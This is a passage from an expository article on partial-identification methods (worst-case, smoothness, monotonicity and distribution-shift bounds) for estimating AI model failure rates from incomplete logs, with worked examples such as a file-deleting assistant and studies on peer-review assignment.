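|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90% | 50% | 1% |
| Agentic, no deletion | 7% | 35% | 4% |
| Agentic, with deletion | 3% | 15% | Unknown |

In the logs, 10% of contexts were agentic. The covered cases contribute 0.90 × 1% + 0.07 × 4% = 1.18%, and deletions add 0 to 3 points, so the bounds are [1.18%, 4.18%]. In current use, 50% of contexts are agentic. The covered cases then contribute 0.50 × 1% + 0.35 × 4% = 1.9%, and deletions add 0 to 15 points, so the bounds are [1.9%, 16.9%].

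Now suppose that 20% of deletions fail. The true rate is then 1.9% + 0.15 × 20% = 4.9%, which is above the first interval's upper limit of 4.18%. That limit uses the logged mix, and although it allows for every deletion failing, in this example it is too low whenever more than about 15% of them fail.

The bounds make no assumption about the outcomes of uncovered cases, but they do assume a particular mix of contexts. Both $\varepsilon$ and $r$ are averages over contexts, so values computed from last season's contexts may not apply to this season's. This is easy to miss in the off-policy literature, where Khan and colleagues, for instance, derive an interval of this type assuming that both policies face the same distribution of contexts.

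Even with the correct 50% share, both point estimates are less than half the true rate. Response weighting sets $u$ to zero, so it gives 1.9%, the lower end of the interval. Rescaling the weights gives 1.9/0.85, or about 2.2%.

If the developer isn't sure of the current mix, the mix can vary too. Let $s$ be the agentic share of use. In percentage points,

$$\theta = 1+1.8\,s+30\,s\,u.$$

Suppose the developer is willing to assert only that $s$ lies between 10% and 60%. The lowest possible rate is 1.18%, with $s=0.1$ and no failed deletions, and the highest is 20.08%, with $s=0.6$ and every deletion failing. Since $\theta$ changes smoothly with $s$ and $u$, every rate in between is possible as well, and the union of the intervals is [1.18%, 20.08%]. It contains the true 4.9%. It would stop being valid if the agentic share rose above 60% and enough deletions failed, so the range for $s$ is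 an assumption that the developer has to defend. (A ratio limit, which caps how much likelier any context may have become, is a more general assumption of the same sort.)

The formula also helps the developer decide what to measure next. Learning that the agentic share is exactly 50% would reduce the interval's width from 18.9 points to 15. Learning instead that 20% of deletions fail, while still knowing only that the agentic share is between 10% and 60%, would reduce the width to 3.9 points, giving [1.78%, 5.68%]. The developer should probably spend the money on grading deletions, perhaps by giving the assistant working copies of file systems or by asking users afterwards. Even learning only that between 10% and 30% of deletions fail would narrow the interval at the 50% share to [3.4%, 6.4%].

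Separate bounds for each type of context show where the uncertainty lies. In the example, the chat rate is exactly 1%, because the logs cover all chat responses, while the agentic rate could be anywhere from 2.8% to 32.8%. The Minneapolis survey of homeless people had a milder version of the same problem. Interviewers failed to find 39% of the men again but 55% of the women, so the interval for women was wider. They found 14 of the 31 women, and 3 of those 14 had a home, so the share of all 31 women with a home was between 10% and 65%.

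### Comparing and adding intervals

A developer choosing between two versions needs bounds on the difference between their rates. Under Manski's general rule, the lowest possible difference is the first version's lower bound minus the second's upper bound, and the highest is the first version's upper bound minus the second's lower bound. The width of this interval is therefore the sum of the widths of the two versions' intervals.

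Suppose a more cautious version deletes files in only 10% of agentic contexts and otherwise behaves the same. At a 50% agentic share, its bounds are [2.3%, 7.3%], against [1.9%, 16.9%] for the version that deletes more. The rate for the version that deletes more could be anywhere from 5.4 points lower to 14.6 points higher than the cautious version's, so the developer can't tell which is safer.

That calculation allows for the case where every deletion by one version fails and none by the other does. If the developer assumes that deletions fail at the same rate $u$ in both versions, the difference in points is $-0.4+10u$, and the range shrinks to −0.4 to +9.6. The version that deletes more is then worse whenever more than 4% of deletions fail, because its extra deletions replace ordinary agentic responses, which fail 4% of the time.

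In 1990 Manski applied the worst-case argument to treatment effects, and his result limits what a developer can learn from logs when users pick their own model. Suppose a share $a$ of users picked model A and the rest picked model B, and the developer wants to know how the failure rate would differ if everyone used A instead of B. The outcomes under A are missing for a share $1-a$ of users, so the interval for A's failure rate has width $1-a$. The outcomes under B are missing for a share $a$, so the interval for B's failure rate has width $a$. The widths add up to $(1-a)+a=1$, so the interval for the difference is always 100 percentage points wide and contains zero. Without further assumptions, the developer cannot tell from such logs which model has the lower failure rate.

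Adding the upper bounds for separate failure types can also overstate the total failure rate. If the 1.9% of covered failures in the example consists of 1.5% minor and 0.4% major ones, deletions could raise either figure by 15 points, giving upper bounds of 16.5% and 15.4%. These add up to 31.9%, but the total failure rate can't exceed 16.9%, because no deletion can be both a minor and a major failure. Each upper bound is sharp by itself, but the two intervals together give only an outer region, which includes pairs of rates that can't occur. Molinari shows that the same thing happens when an analyst bounds a whole distribution one threshold at a time.

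### Rare behaviours

Worst-case bounds are least informative for rare behaviours, which are often the ones developers worry about most. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 20 per 100,000 covered responses and the logs do not cover 2% of current cases. The lower bound assumes that no uncovered case shows the behaviour, which gives 0.98 × 20 = 19.6 per 100,000. The upper bound assumes that every uncovered case does, which gives 19.6 + 2,000, or about 2,020 per 100,000, roughly a hundred times higher.

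| Uncovered share | Lower bound, per 100,000 | Upper bound, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18.0 | 10,018 |
| 2% | 19.6 | 2,020 |
| 0.2% | 20.0 | 220 |
| 0.02% | 20.0 | 40 |

The upper bound stays below about twice the covered rate only if the uncovered share is no larger than the covered rate. For a behaviour that occurs 20 times per 100,000 responses, the logs would have to cover at least 99.98% of current use. Few developers could show this, especially soon after adding a tool.

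The covered rate hardly affects the upper bound at this scale. If it doubled to 40 per 100,000, the upper bound with 2% uncovered would rise only from about 2,020 to 2,039 per 100,000.

The lower bound is still informative. If the developer's standard allows no more than 10 cases per 100,000, a lower bound of 19.6 shows that the model fails it, however well the model behaves in the uncovered cases. A developer can therefore use logs with partial coverage to show that a rare behaviour is too common, but needs nearly complete coverage to show that the model meets the standard.

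### Contaminated and corrupted records

So far the developer has known which cases lack evidence, but sometimes the log contains bad records and nobody knows which ones. Horowitz and Manski (1992) derive bounds for two models of such errors in *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data*, the working-paper version of a 1995 article. In both models, the analyst knows only that at most a share $p$ of the records is bad.

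The *contaminated* model assumes that errors have nothing to do with the true outcomes. An example would be a log in which up to 1% of the records are automated test traffic that nobody marked. The remaining records are then a fair sample of real use. If a share $q$ of all records shows the behaviour, and a share $b$ of the bad ones does, then $q=(1-p)\theta+p\,b$. Solving for $\theta$ and letting $b$ run from 0 to 1 gives

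$$\frac{q-p}{1-p}\;\le\;\theta\;\le\;\frac{q}{1-p}.$$

The *corrupted* model allows errors to depend on the true outcomes. Suppose a bug overwrites labels mostly in long sessions, where more goes wrong. The good records no longer represent all use, so the analyst has to allow for two unknowns: what the bad records show and what they should have shown. The bounds become

$$q-p\;\le\;\theta\;\le\;q+p.$$

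In both models the analyst cuts the interval off at 0 and 1.

For rare behaviours, the upper bound depends heavily on the choice of error model. Suppose the behaviour appears in $q$ = 20 of every 100,000 records and $p$ = 1% of records are bad. The contaminated model gives an upper bound of 20.2 per 100,000, because removing junk records can raise the rate only slightly. The corrupted model gives 1,020. The lower bound is zero in both, since the bad records could account for every case found. Horowitz and Manski call the error share at which a bound first becomes uninformative the *identification breakdown point*. In this example, the lower bound reaches that point when 20 records per 100,000 are bad.

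Unlogged traffic fits the corrupted model better, since customers who opt out of data retention may use the model for different things, which affects how it behaves. Horowitz and Manski analyse a similar case using official statistics on US household incomes in 1989. Up to 12.1% of households had given incomplete answers or none, and the Census Bureau filled in the gaps with estimates. The published figures put 51.5% of households below $30,000. Under the corrupted model, where the estimates could be wrong in any direction, the share of all households that would have reported an income below $30,000 lies between 39.4% and 63.6%. Under the contaminated model, the range is 44.8% to 58.6%.

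The corrupted interval is 24.2 points wide, twice the share of households with missing answers, because a reader of the published table can't separate real answers from estimated ones. The Bureau could separate them, and if it had published the responding households' answers on their own, the reader could have used the basic worst-case bounds, which would have been at most 12.1 points wide. Similarly, a developer who scales up the logged rate to cover all traffic and publishes only the total leaves readers with more uncertainty than one who publishes the logged rate and the share of traffic that has no logs.

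A developer usually knows how much traffic went unlogged, and so can apply the basic bounds by counting all of that traffic as uncovered. If the file-deleting assistant's logs and replays represent only 80% of use, and the remaining 20% leaves no records, the bounds of [1.9%, 16.9%] apply to the 80%, and the bounds for all use are [1.52%, 33.52%]. If the developer could show that the decision to opt out was unrelated to the behaviour, as the contaminated model assumes, the unlogged traffic would have the same rate as the rest and would not widen the bounds.

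### Width and credibility

An obvious objection is that nobody can use an interval from 1.52% to 33.52%. Manski has heard this since he first presented the method. In *The Lure of Incredible Certitude* (2018), he recalls the econometrician Jerry Hausman telling him at a conference in 1988 that a client needs a single number and can't be given a bound.

Applied work offers some support for Hausman. *Bounding the per-protocol effect in randomized trials* analysed a colorectal cancer screening trial and found that the bounds without assumptions were too wide to reveal much about whether screening works. *Partial Identification of the Average Causal Effect in Multiple Study Populations* combined several genetic studies of drinking in pregnancy and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder in children. The combined bounds were narrower but still did not show whether drinking raised or lowered the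 risk.

Manski replies that an analyst who reports a single number hides the uncertainty inside an assumption. The assumption has to be strong, because it must rule out all but one of the possibilities the data allow. He calls one common version "wishful extrapolation", in which the analyst uses an untenable assumption to extend findings to cases the data don't cover. Reporting 2.2% for the file-deleting assistant would be an example, because it assumes that deletions fail as often as chat and ordinary agentic work combined, and the developer has no evidence for this.

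The logs could not reveal the mistake either. Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, notes that data can't refute an assumption about missing outcomes alone but may refute one about the whole population. The bounds are useful for testing the second kind of assumption. If another method, such as a learned simulator, estimates the assistant's overall failure rate at 1.5%, below the lower bound of 1.9%, then either the simulator or the inputs to the bound are wrong. This check works even though the interval is 15 percentage points wide.

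Manski also answers the claim that clients need a single number. He argues that people vary greatly in how they handle uncertainty, and that there is little evidence that the public as a whole can't cope with it. Acting as if one possibility were certain simplifies decisions but can make them worse. He suggests that the Congressional Budget Office, which predicts what US legislation will cost, publish a low and a high figure for each bill. If the law requires a single figure, the office can choose one within the range by some fixed convention.

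Sharp bounds already include every conclusion the evidence supports, so the objection that reporting bounds is needlessly timid has little force against them. Manski quotes a form of this objection from the philosopher Kyle Stanford, who observes that most thinkers see no reason to "believe the least we can get away with" when the evidence justifies believing more.

Manski seems to be right about what the logs establish, and Hausman is right that a developer often can't stop there. Manski doesn't recommend stopping there either. In the screening trial, the analysts added assumptions they considered fairly reasonable, under which screening everyone would lower cancer risk by at most 0.6 percentage points. This was useful to compare with the 0.2-point fall the trial had measured between everyone invited to screening, including those who never went, and everyone who wasn't invited.

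A developer studying a rare behaviour can do something similar. The upper bound of 2,020 per 100,000 assumes that every uncovered response shows the behaviour, which is implausible for most new tools. If the developer can defend the claim that at most 1 in 100 uncovered responses shows it, the upper bound falls to 39.6 per 100,000. That claim still allows uncovered responses to show the behaviour at up to 50 times the rate of covered ones. Anyone who doubts the new bound can challenge the claim, and could start by grading a few hundred uncovered responses.

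## Narrower bounds from smoothness and monotonicity

A developer who claims that at most 1 in 100 uncovered responses shows a behaviour needs to justify the claim, and may be able to do so using the covered cases that most resemble the uncovered ones. For example, if deletions rarely fail in small or large projects, they probably don't fail half the time in medium-sized ones. A *smoothness* assumption turns this reasoning into a bound by limiting how much the behaviour rate can change between similar cases. A *monotonicity* assumption limits only the direction of the change.

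### One uncovered case

In a variant of the file-deleting example, the logged version could delete files in two pilot programmes, one with small projects and one with large ones. Deletions failed 2% of the time in the small projects and 5% in the large ones. The current version also deletes files in medium-sized projects, where nobody has graded the results. On the developer's scale of project size, the medium-sized projects lie 0.1 above the small ones and 0.3 below the large ones.

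Suppose the failure rate is *Lipschitz*, meaning that it changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, with $L=0.1$, or 10 percentage points. The small projects then limit the rate for medium-sized projects to 2% ± 1 point, or 1% to 3%. The large projects limit it to 5% ± 3 points, or 2% to 8%. Both limits hold, so the rate lies between 2% and 3%.

With $L=0.2$, the small projects limit the rate to between 0% and 4% and the large ones limit it to between 0% and 11%, so the rate lies between 0% and 4%. Doubling $L$ makes the interval four times as wide because the large projects no longer provide a lower limit above 0%.

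The pilots also set a minimum for $L$. They are 0.4 apart and their rates differ by 3 points, so $L$ must be at least 0.075. At that minimum, the interval shrinks to a single value, 2.75%, which lies on the straight line between the two pilots. A developer who adopts the smallest $L$ consistent with the data is therefore interpolating linearly, with no allowance for error.

If the ungraded deletions make up 15% of current use and everything else contributes 1.9 points, as before, then setting $L=0.1$ bounds the overall failure rate between 2.2% and 2.35%. The worst-case interval was 1.9% to 16.9%, so the assumption removes 99% of its width. But if 20% of these deletions fail, the true rate is 4.9%, well above the new interval. The interval would include that rate only if $L$ were at least 1.8, eighteen times the assumed value.

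### Bounding every uncovered case

Khan and colleagues extend this reasoning to a whole policy, one kind of action at a time. For deletions, let $\mu(x)$ be the failure rate in context $x$ and $\pi(x)$ the probability that the current model deletes something. Let $C$ be the set of contexts in which the logged model sometimes deleted files. The contribution of deletions to the overall failure rate is then

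$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\pi(X)\mu(X)\mathbf 1\{X\in C\}]}_{\text{identified}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\pi(X)\mu(X)\mathbf 1\{X\notin C\}]}_{\text{not identified}}.$$

Response weighting can estimate the first term. For the second, the analyst assumes that $|\mu(x)-\mu(x')|\le L\,d(x,x')$ for every pair of contexts, where $d$ is a chosen distance. The assumption concerns average outcomes because single outcomes are too noisy to satisfy it with any moderate $L$. For example, two nearly identical deletions can end differently.

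To find the lower bound, give each of the $n$ contexts in the sample an unknown rate $t_i$ and solve

$$\min_{t_1,\dots,t_n}\ \frac1n\sum_{i\notin C}\pi(x_i)\,t_i$$

subject to three conditions:

- $|t_i-t_j|\le L\,d(x_i,x_j)$ for every pair,
- $t_j=\hat\mu(x_j)$ for every covered context, where $\hat\mu$ is the rate fitted to the logs,
- $0\le t_i\le 1$.

Maximising the same sum gives the upper bound. These are linear programs, which normally require a numerical solver, but this pair has an explicit solution. The lowest possible rate in an uncovered context is

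$$t_i^-=\max\Big\{0,\ \max_{j\in C}\big[\hat\mu(x_j)-L\,d(x_i,x_j)\big]\Big\},$$

and the highest is the smaller of 1 and $\min_{j\in C}[\hat\mu(x_j)+L\,d(x_i,x_j)]$. This is the calculation from the deletion example, repeated for each uncovered context.

The triangle inequality makes limits between two uncovered contexts redundant. Suppose covered context 1 limits uncovered context 2, which in turn limits uncovered context 3. The resulting lower limit on context 3 is $\hat\mu(x_1)-L\,[d(x_1,x_2)+d(x_2,x_3)]$. The direct limit from context 1, $\hat\mu(x_1)-L\,d(x_1,x_3)$, is at least as high because $d(x_1,x_3)\le d(x_1,x_2)+d(x_2,x_3)$. Khan and colleagues also show that all uncovered contexts can take their lowest values at once without breaking any condition, so the bounds are sharp. The explicit solution takes on the order of $n^2$ steps, compared with $n^5$ in the worst case for a general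 solver. *Sharp Bounds on Continuous Treatment Effects under Unobserved Confounding* (2026) uses a bound of the same form and traces it to a 1934 result by McShane on extending functions.

If the logged model never deleted a file, $C$ is empty and the method gives only the worst-case bounds. To narrow them, the developer would have to measure distance between whole cases, including responses, and argue that deleting a file is close to, say, overwriting one.

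As the data grow, the estimated bounds converge to the sharp ones, provided the fitted rates converge to the true rates wherever the logs have coverage. But convergence can be slow. If each context has $d$ dimensions, the mean squared error shrinks roughly as $n^{-2/(d+2)}$, and Khan and colleagues prove that no method can do much better in general. Halving the typical error takes about 128 times as much data with five dimensions and 4,096 times as much with ten. Halving it for worst-case bounds takes four times as much, whatever the number of dimensions.

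The slow rate also rules out the usual confidence intervals. *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (Koo, Stuart and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by linking each uncovered case to a single covered one, slightly inside the well-covered region. The resulting bounds are wider than the sharp ones but allow the usual confidence intervals. In simulations, the 95% intervals contained the true effect at least 95% of the time, while those from a method that assumed full overlap contained it as little as 59% of the time.

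### Tests on yeast and news articles

Khan and colleagues tested the bounds on two datasets for which they could calculate the true value or estimate it separately. In the first, a policy guesses which of four classes a yeast sample belongs to and scores 1 if it is right. The target policy guesses each class with the probability that a logistic regression assigns to it. The logging policy does the same but never guesses a class whose probability is below 5%.

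With $L=3$, the bounds contained the true score, to within 0.01, in 65% of samples of 1,000 cases and 97% of samples of 10,000. The worst-case bounds did so in 75% and 99%. Even the worst-case bounds often missed in small samples because of sampling error in their estimated endpoints. Neither set of bounds allowed for this error.

The yeast data also show that a small log may be compatible with a value of $L$ that a larger log would rule out. At $L=2$, the fitted rates satisfied the limit in every sample of 1,000 cases but in only 11% of samples of 10,000.

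The second dataset records visits to Yahoo's front page in May 2009, when the site chose its featured article at random. Khan and colleagues simulated a logging policy that showed only the more promising half of the articles to users who seemed unlikely to click. They then evaluated policies that applied this restriction to fewer users. Between 4.3% and 16.8% of cases lacked overlap, depending on the policy. With $L=1$, the smoothness intervals were 73.5% to 91.5% narrower than the worst-case ones, and the reduction was largest for the policy with the fewest cases lacking overlap.

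At the larger values of $L$, the intervals consistently overlapped the 95% confidence interval from the original random data, which served as a check. Predictions from the fitted model alone, with no allowance for error outside the covered cases, overestimated the click rate.

### Monotonicity and the assignment of reviewers

The monotonicity assumption doesn't require a value for $L$. If deletions fail at least as often in larger projects as in smaller ones, the failure rate in medium-sized projects must lie between 2% and 5%. Adding the smoothness limit with $L=0.2$ narrows this to 2% to 4%. Khan and colleagues show that when there are many uncovered cases, they can limit each other, so the developer has to solve the full linear program to combine the two assumptions.

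For projects larger than any in the pilots, monotonicity gives a lower limit of 5% and no upper limit below 100%. This is a serious weakness if users keep giving the model bigger tasks. The assumption may also be false, because a model might ask for confirmation before deleting anything in a large project and so fail less often there.

*Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) applied both assumptions to real decisions. Some computer science conferences assign reviewers to papers partly at random, because groups of reviewers had conspired to review each other's work. The organisers cap the probability of any match, for example at 52% for AAAI 2022. This randomness lets researchers estimate how other assignment rules would have performed. The study used 8,450 AAAI papers and 95 papers from a workshop on privacy, and measured quality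 by the expertise reviewers reported on their assigned papers.

Some outcomes were missing because the original procedure could never have made some of the matches that a new rule would make. Some reviewers submitted nothing, and Saveski and colleagues filled in the average score for their reviews, assuming that they were simply busy. Others submitted only some of their reviews, or lost an assignment when the organisers changed it by hand. The study bounded these missing scores, since a reviewer might skip a paper because it was a bad match.

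Monotonicity here means that a better match on every measure never lowers expertise. The measures were the reviewer's stated interest, the similarity between the paper and the reviewer's own work and, at AAAI, the overlap in subject areas. Where the assumption could rank two observed matches, the ratings agreed with it in 80% of comparisons at the workshop and 76% at AAAI, counting ties as agreement. These rates support monotonicity only moderately, but because individual ratings are noisy, the exceptions don't refute it for averages.

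For smoothness, the study used values of $L$ that 10%, 5% or 1% of observed comparisons would violate. At AAAI these were 30, 40 and 100. Such large values were still useful because the median uncovered match was only 0.0011 away from an observed one. With $L=40$, the median match's score could differ from its observed neighbour's by at most 0.044 on a scale from 0 to 5.

Worst-case bounds were too wide to be useful for most changes to the AAAI rule. The monotonicity bounds showed that giving little weight to text similarity would have lowered expertise. Saveski and colleagues also compared the best assignment with a deliberately bad one. This comparison used only matches that the original procedure could have made, so the only missing data came from lost reviews. The smoothness column uses the 5% values of $L$.

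| Assignment | Worst-case | Monotonicity | Smoothness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop, best | 2.612 to 2.705 | 2.655 to 2.678 | 2.650 to 2.674 |
| Workshop, bad | 2.552 to 2.613 | 2.552 to 2.599 | 2.552 to 2.594 |
| AAAI, best | 3.392 to 3.521 | 3.476 to 3.478 | 3.476 to 3.481 |
| AAAI, bad | 3.259 to 3.385 | 3.339 to 3.342 | 3.340 to 3.344 |

At the workshop, the worst-case intervals for the two assignments overlap slightly, but assuming either smoothness or monotonicity separates them. These are meant to be 95% confidence intervals, but the printed formula divides the variance of the average by the number of reviews a second time, so the margins for sampling error are probably too small. The table is therefore better evidence of how much each assumption narrows the bounds than of how precise the score estimates are. The close agreement between the last two columns is also weaker support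 than it looks, because both assumptions rely on the same few measures of a match.

### Choosing L

Covered cases can show that $L$ is too small. If two of them have rates $\hat\mu(x_i)$ and $\hat\mu(x_j)$, then apart from estimation error $L$ must be at least

$$\frac{|\hat\mu(x_i)-\hat\mu(x_j)|}{d(x_i,x_j)}.$$

The largest such slope is a lower bound on $L$, and Khan and colleagues warn that the rate may change much faster where there are no data. For example, a developer might have withheld the delete tool from medium-sized projects because they had no backups. The failure rate would then jump where the logs stop, and no slope between the two pilots would reveal it. Koo and colleagues likewise say that whether a given $L$ is large enough is "generally unverifiable".

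The largest slope is also sensitive to noise, since badly estimated rates for two close cases can make the slope between them huge. Ma, Huang and Namkoong (2025), in *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap*, therefore take a high percentile of the slopes from each covered case and use the largest of these percentiles as a guide to $L$. In their simulation, intervals were reliable at the 95th percentile ($L$ of about 14) but could understate the uncertainty at the 80th ($L$ of about 5). On data from an experiment that offered bonuses to unemployed people who found work, the 80th percentile was enough. No single percentile is safe in every setting, and discarding the steepest slopes is risky if the developer is looking for a rare condition that triggers bad behaviour.

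A modest error in $L$ may do little harm when the true rate is smooth, but it could do more if the rate jumps. In one of Koo and colleagues' simulations with a smooth rate, intervals computed with half the correct $L$ still contained the true effect 97% of the time, and those computed with a quarter of it, 93%.

Khan and colleagues advise against committing to one value of $L$. The developer can instead decide what the model must achieve, find the values of $L$ for which the bounds guarantee it, and judge whether the true value could lie outside that range. The value of $L$ beyond which the guarantee fails is called the *breakdown value*. One of the Yahoo policies was guaranteed to reach a click rate of 4.5% as long as $L$ was at most 0.5. In the deletion example, the upper bound on the overall failure rate is $2.2+1.5L$ percentage points, so the model meets a standard of 2.5% for any $L$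 up to 0.2.

For rare behaviours, the upper bound is useful only if $L$ is very small. If a behaviour occurs in 20 of every 100,000 responses in the nearest covered group, the upper bound for a group 0.1 away stays within 40 per 100,000 only if $L$ is at most 0.002. Comparing slopes that small takes many graded responses, because even with 100,000 in a group, the 95% margin of error on its rate is about 9 per 100,000.

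### Distance between texts

Prompts have no obvious scale as project size does, so a developer would probably measure the distance between them in an embedding, as *OTROPE* does when it assumes that a judge's errors change smoothly with meaning. Khan and colleagues note that the bounds are loose in spaces with very many dimensions, because most points are far apart. Text embeddings often have hundreds of dimensions.

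Nearby prompts can also produce very different behaviour. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared the probabilities of two matched answers, one of them reckless, with and without a short English label in the prompt. Before any fine-tuning, adding the label multiplied the odds of the reckless answer relative to the other by between 55 and 1.2 million (an increase of 4 to 14 nats in log-odds).

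Suppose the model must give one of the two answers, the odds of the reckless answer start at 1 to 1,000, and the label moves the prompt by 0.05 in the embedding. Increasing the log-odds by 4 nats raises the reckless share from 0.1% to about 5%, so $L$ must be at least 1. Increasing them by 14 nats raises the share to 99.9%, which requires an $L$ of about 20. At that value, a covered prompt places no limit on the reckless share for prompts more than 0.05 away, and most uncovered cases return to their worst-case bounds.

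Less loaded changes of wording can also change a model's output. *When Stability Fails* (2026) gave models identical gene data and two similar requests for the 20 most important genes. Depending on the model, the two lists ranged from nearly the same to barely overlapping, even when each request gave stable answers over repeated runs. Running each logged prompt many times would therefore not reveal this sensitivity to wording. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026), rewording a request changed which model gained more from step-by-step reasoning in 13% of model pairs on a set of school maths problems. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) reviews similar effects from formatting and from the position of information in a prompt.

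Because text is easy to generate, a developer can try to refute a proposed $L$ by rewording logged prompts, replaying them and comparing the graded rates. One clear violation is enough to reject the value. Passing the test is much weaker evidence for the value, because the developer may not have tried a wording that would violate it.

Smoothness is more plausible for averages over many wordings. A developer could describe contexts by task length and number of tools, and assume that the average failure rate changes gradually with both. Abrupt effects of particular phrases then average out, as long as the mix of phrases for a given kind of task stays the same. That mix could change suddenly if a popular app started adding one phrase to every request.

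The mix of responses also matters when an analyst sorts them into kinds, as the worst-case bounds require. In *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data*, Schweisthal, Frauen and colleagues (2026) sort a system's responses into a few groups because the system's randomness often produces only local variations. They choose groups that predict outcomes and occur across many contexts. They prove that a value computed from the groups also holds for the actual responses if the mix within each group stays the same, or if all responses in a group have the same expected outcome. To keep the mix the same, they draw new responses from the old system until one falls in the desired group.

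A developer evaluating a new model can't do that, because the new model writes its own responses. Suppose the group "edits a file" contains small edits, which fail 1% of the time, and large ones, which fail 10% of the time. If 80% of the logged model's edits were small, the group's failure rate in the logs is 2.8%. If only half of the new model's edits are small, its failure rate is 5.5%, even though the logs contain both kinds of edit and the uncovered share is zero.

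## Bounds that limit the size of an uncorrected shift

The logs in the editing example contain both small and large edits, but in the wrong proportions. Logs can also contain contexts in the wrong proportions. A developer can correct the response shift by replaying logged contexts and still not know how the mix of contexts has changed, perhaps because next month's users haven't written anything yet. The developer can then bound the behaviour rate by assuming a limit on how much the mix has changed.

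As before, $m(x)$ is the current model's rate of the behaviour in context $x$, and $P$ and $Q$ are the mixes of contexts in the logs and in current use, respectively. Replay gives $\theta_P=\mathbb{E}_P[m(X)]$, but the developer wants $\theta=\mathbb{E}_Q[m(X)]$. In the earlier example, the model misbehaved in 1% of chat contexts and 6% of agentic ones, and the agentic share rose from 10% to 50%. Replay gave 1.5%, while the true rate was 3.5%.

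### Total variation

The *total variation distance* between $P$ and $Q$ is the share of use that would have to move to turn one mix into the other. It equals the sum of $Q(x)-P(x)$ over all contexts that have become more common. Since $m$ lies between 0 and 1,

$$\theta-\theta_P=\sum_x\big[Q(x)-P(x)\big]\,m(x)\;\le\sum_{x:\,Q(x)>P(x)}\big[Q(x)-P(x)\big].$$

The same argument applied to $1-m$ limits how far the rate can fall. If the distance is at most $\delta$, then

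$$\theta_P-\delta\;\le\;\theta\;\le\;\theta_P+\delta,$$

and the analyst cuts the interval off at 0 and 1. In the example, 40% of use moved from chat to agentic work, so the interval runs from 0 to 41.5%. It is this wide because it allows for the model always failing in the contexts that grew and never failing in the ones that shrank.

### A ratio limit

A *ratio limit* $\Lambda$ restricts every context separately. It requires $1/\Lambda\le r(x)\le\Lambda$, where $r(x)$ is how many times likelier context $x$ is in current use than in the logs. Since $\theta=\mathbb{E}_P[r(X)\,m(X)]$,

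$$\frac{\theta_P}{\Lambda}\;\le\;\theta\;\le\;\Lambda\,\theta_P.$$

These bounds ignore the fact that probabilities sum to one. If some contexts become more common, others must become less so. To use this, apply the same bounds to the share of responses *without* the behaviour, $1-\theta$, which gives

$$1-\Lambda(1-\theta_P)\;\le\;\theta\;\le\;1-\frac{1-\theta_P}{\Lambda}.$$

Both pairs of bounds hold, so the analyst keeps the larger of the two lower bounds and the smaller of the two upper bounds. With $\Lambda=2$ and $\theta_P=50\%$, the simple interval is 25% to 100% and the tightened one is 25% to 75%. The tightening lowers the upper bound only when $\theta_P$ exceeds $1/(\Lambda+1)$, so it almost never changes the interval for rare behaviours.

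In the example, agentic contexts became five times as common, so $\Lambda$ must be at least 5. At $\Lambda=5$ the interval is 0.3% to 7.5%. A developer who also knows the rates for chat and agentic work can narrow it. The agentic share must lie between 2% and 50% at the same $\Lambda$, so the rate lies between 1.1% and 3.5%. But this assumes that the mix within each kind of context has stayed the same.

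### Chi-square distance

The *chi-square distance* averages the squared change in probability over the logged contexts: $\chi^2=\mathbb{E}_P[(r(X)-1)^2]$. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Gets Worse*, use it to study AI agents that propose changes to themselves, where the changes an agent proposes may differ from those on which developers calibrated its tests. Their proof carries over directly to contexts. Since $r$ averages to 1 over the logs,

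$$\theta-\theta_P=\mathbb{E}_P\big[(r(X)-1)(m(X)-\theta_P)\big],$$

and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the average of a product, gives

$$|\theta-\theta_P|\;\le\;\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}_P(m(X))\;\chi^2}.$$

Context reweighting divides the effective sample size by $1+\chi^2$, where $\chi^2$ is the distance. In the example, $\chi^2$ is 1.78, so reweighting reduced the effective sample size from 1,000 cases to 360.

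This bound uses the variance of the *rates* across contexts. In the example, the rates have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so the bound is 1.5% ± 2 points, and its upper end equals the true value of 3.5%. A developer who doesn't know how the rates vary must use the variance of the labels, $\theta_P(1-\theta_P)$, which is always at least as large. In the example, this increases the margin to 16 points.

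Replaying each context twice would reveal the difference, because the share of contexts where both responses show the behaviour estimates the average of $m^2$. For a rare behaviour, this could take tens of millions of replays.

### The three bounds for a rare behaviour

Suppose replay finds a behaviour in 20 of every 100,000 responses, and one kind of context has grown from 10% to 20% of use. The total variation distance is 10%, the chi-square distance is 0.11, and no kind of context has more than doubled its share of use or lost more than half of it.

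| What the developer assumes | Lower bound, per 100,000 | Upper bound, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation at most 10% | 0 | 10,020 |
| Chi-square at most 0.11 | 0 | 491 |
| Chi-square at most 0.11, and rates vary across contexts with a standard deviation of 60 per 100,000 | 0 | 40 |
| Ratio limit of 2 | 10 | 40 |

If the behaviour occurs only in the kind of context that became more common, the true rate is now 40, which is exactly the bound in the last two rows.

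A ratio limit suits rare behaviour because its bounds scale with the rate. If the replayed rate were 2 per 100,000 instead of 20, the ratio interval would be ten times narrower, while the total variation interval would hardly change. The chi-square interval with unknown rates would narrow by an intermediate amount, because its margin shrinks with the square root of $\theta_P$.

The ratio limit gives these narrow bounds because it is a stronger assumption. Even if a broad kind of context has only doubled in frequency, a specific context within it may have grown by much more. Suppose the behaviour occurs only in response to one unusual request, which makes up 0.02% of logged contexts and always triggers it. If that request becomes ten times as common, the behaviour rate rises from 20 to 200 per 100,000. Total variation would be only 0.18%, and reweighting would reduce the effective sample size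 by less than 2%, so a developer looking at overall measures of drift would probably conclude that nothing had changed.

For other shifts, a ratio limit can be needlessly strict. Suppose a measure of task length is normally distributed and its mean rises by a tenth of a standard deviation. The chi-square distance is only 0.01, but no finite $\Lambda$ is large enough because the ratio keeps growing with task length. In *Long Story Short*, Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021) make a similar objection to worst-case limits in studies of hidden causes, where limits on averages are enough to bound the error.

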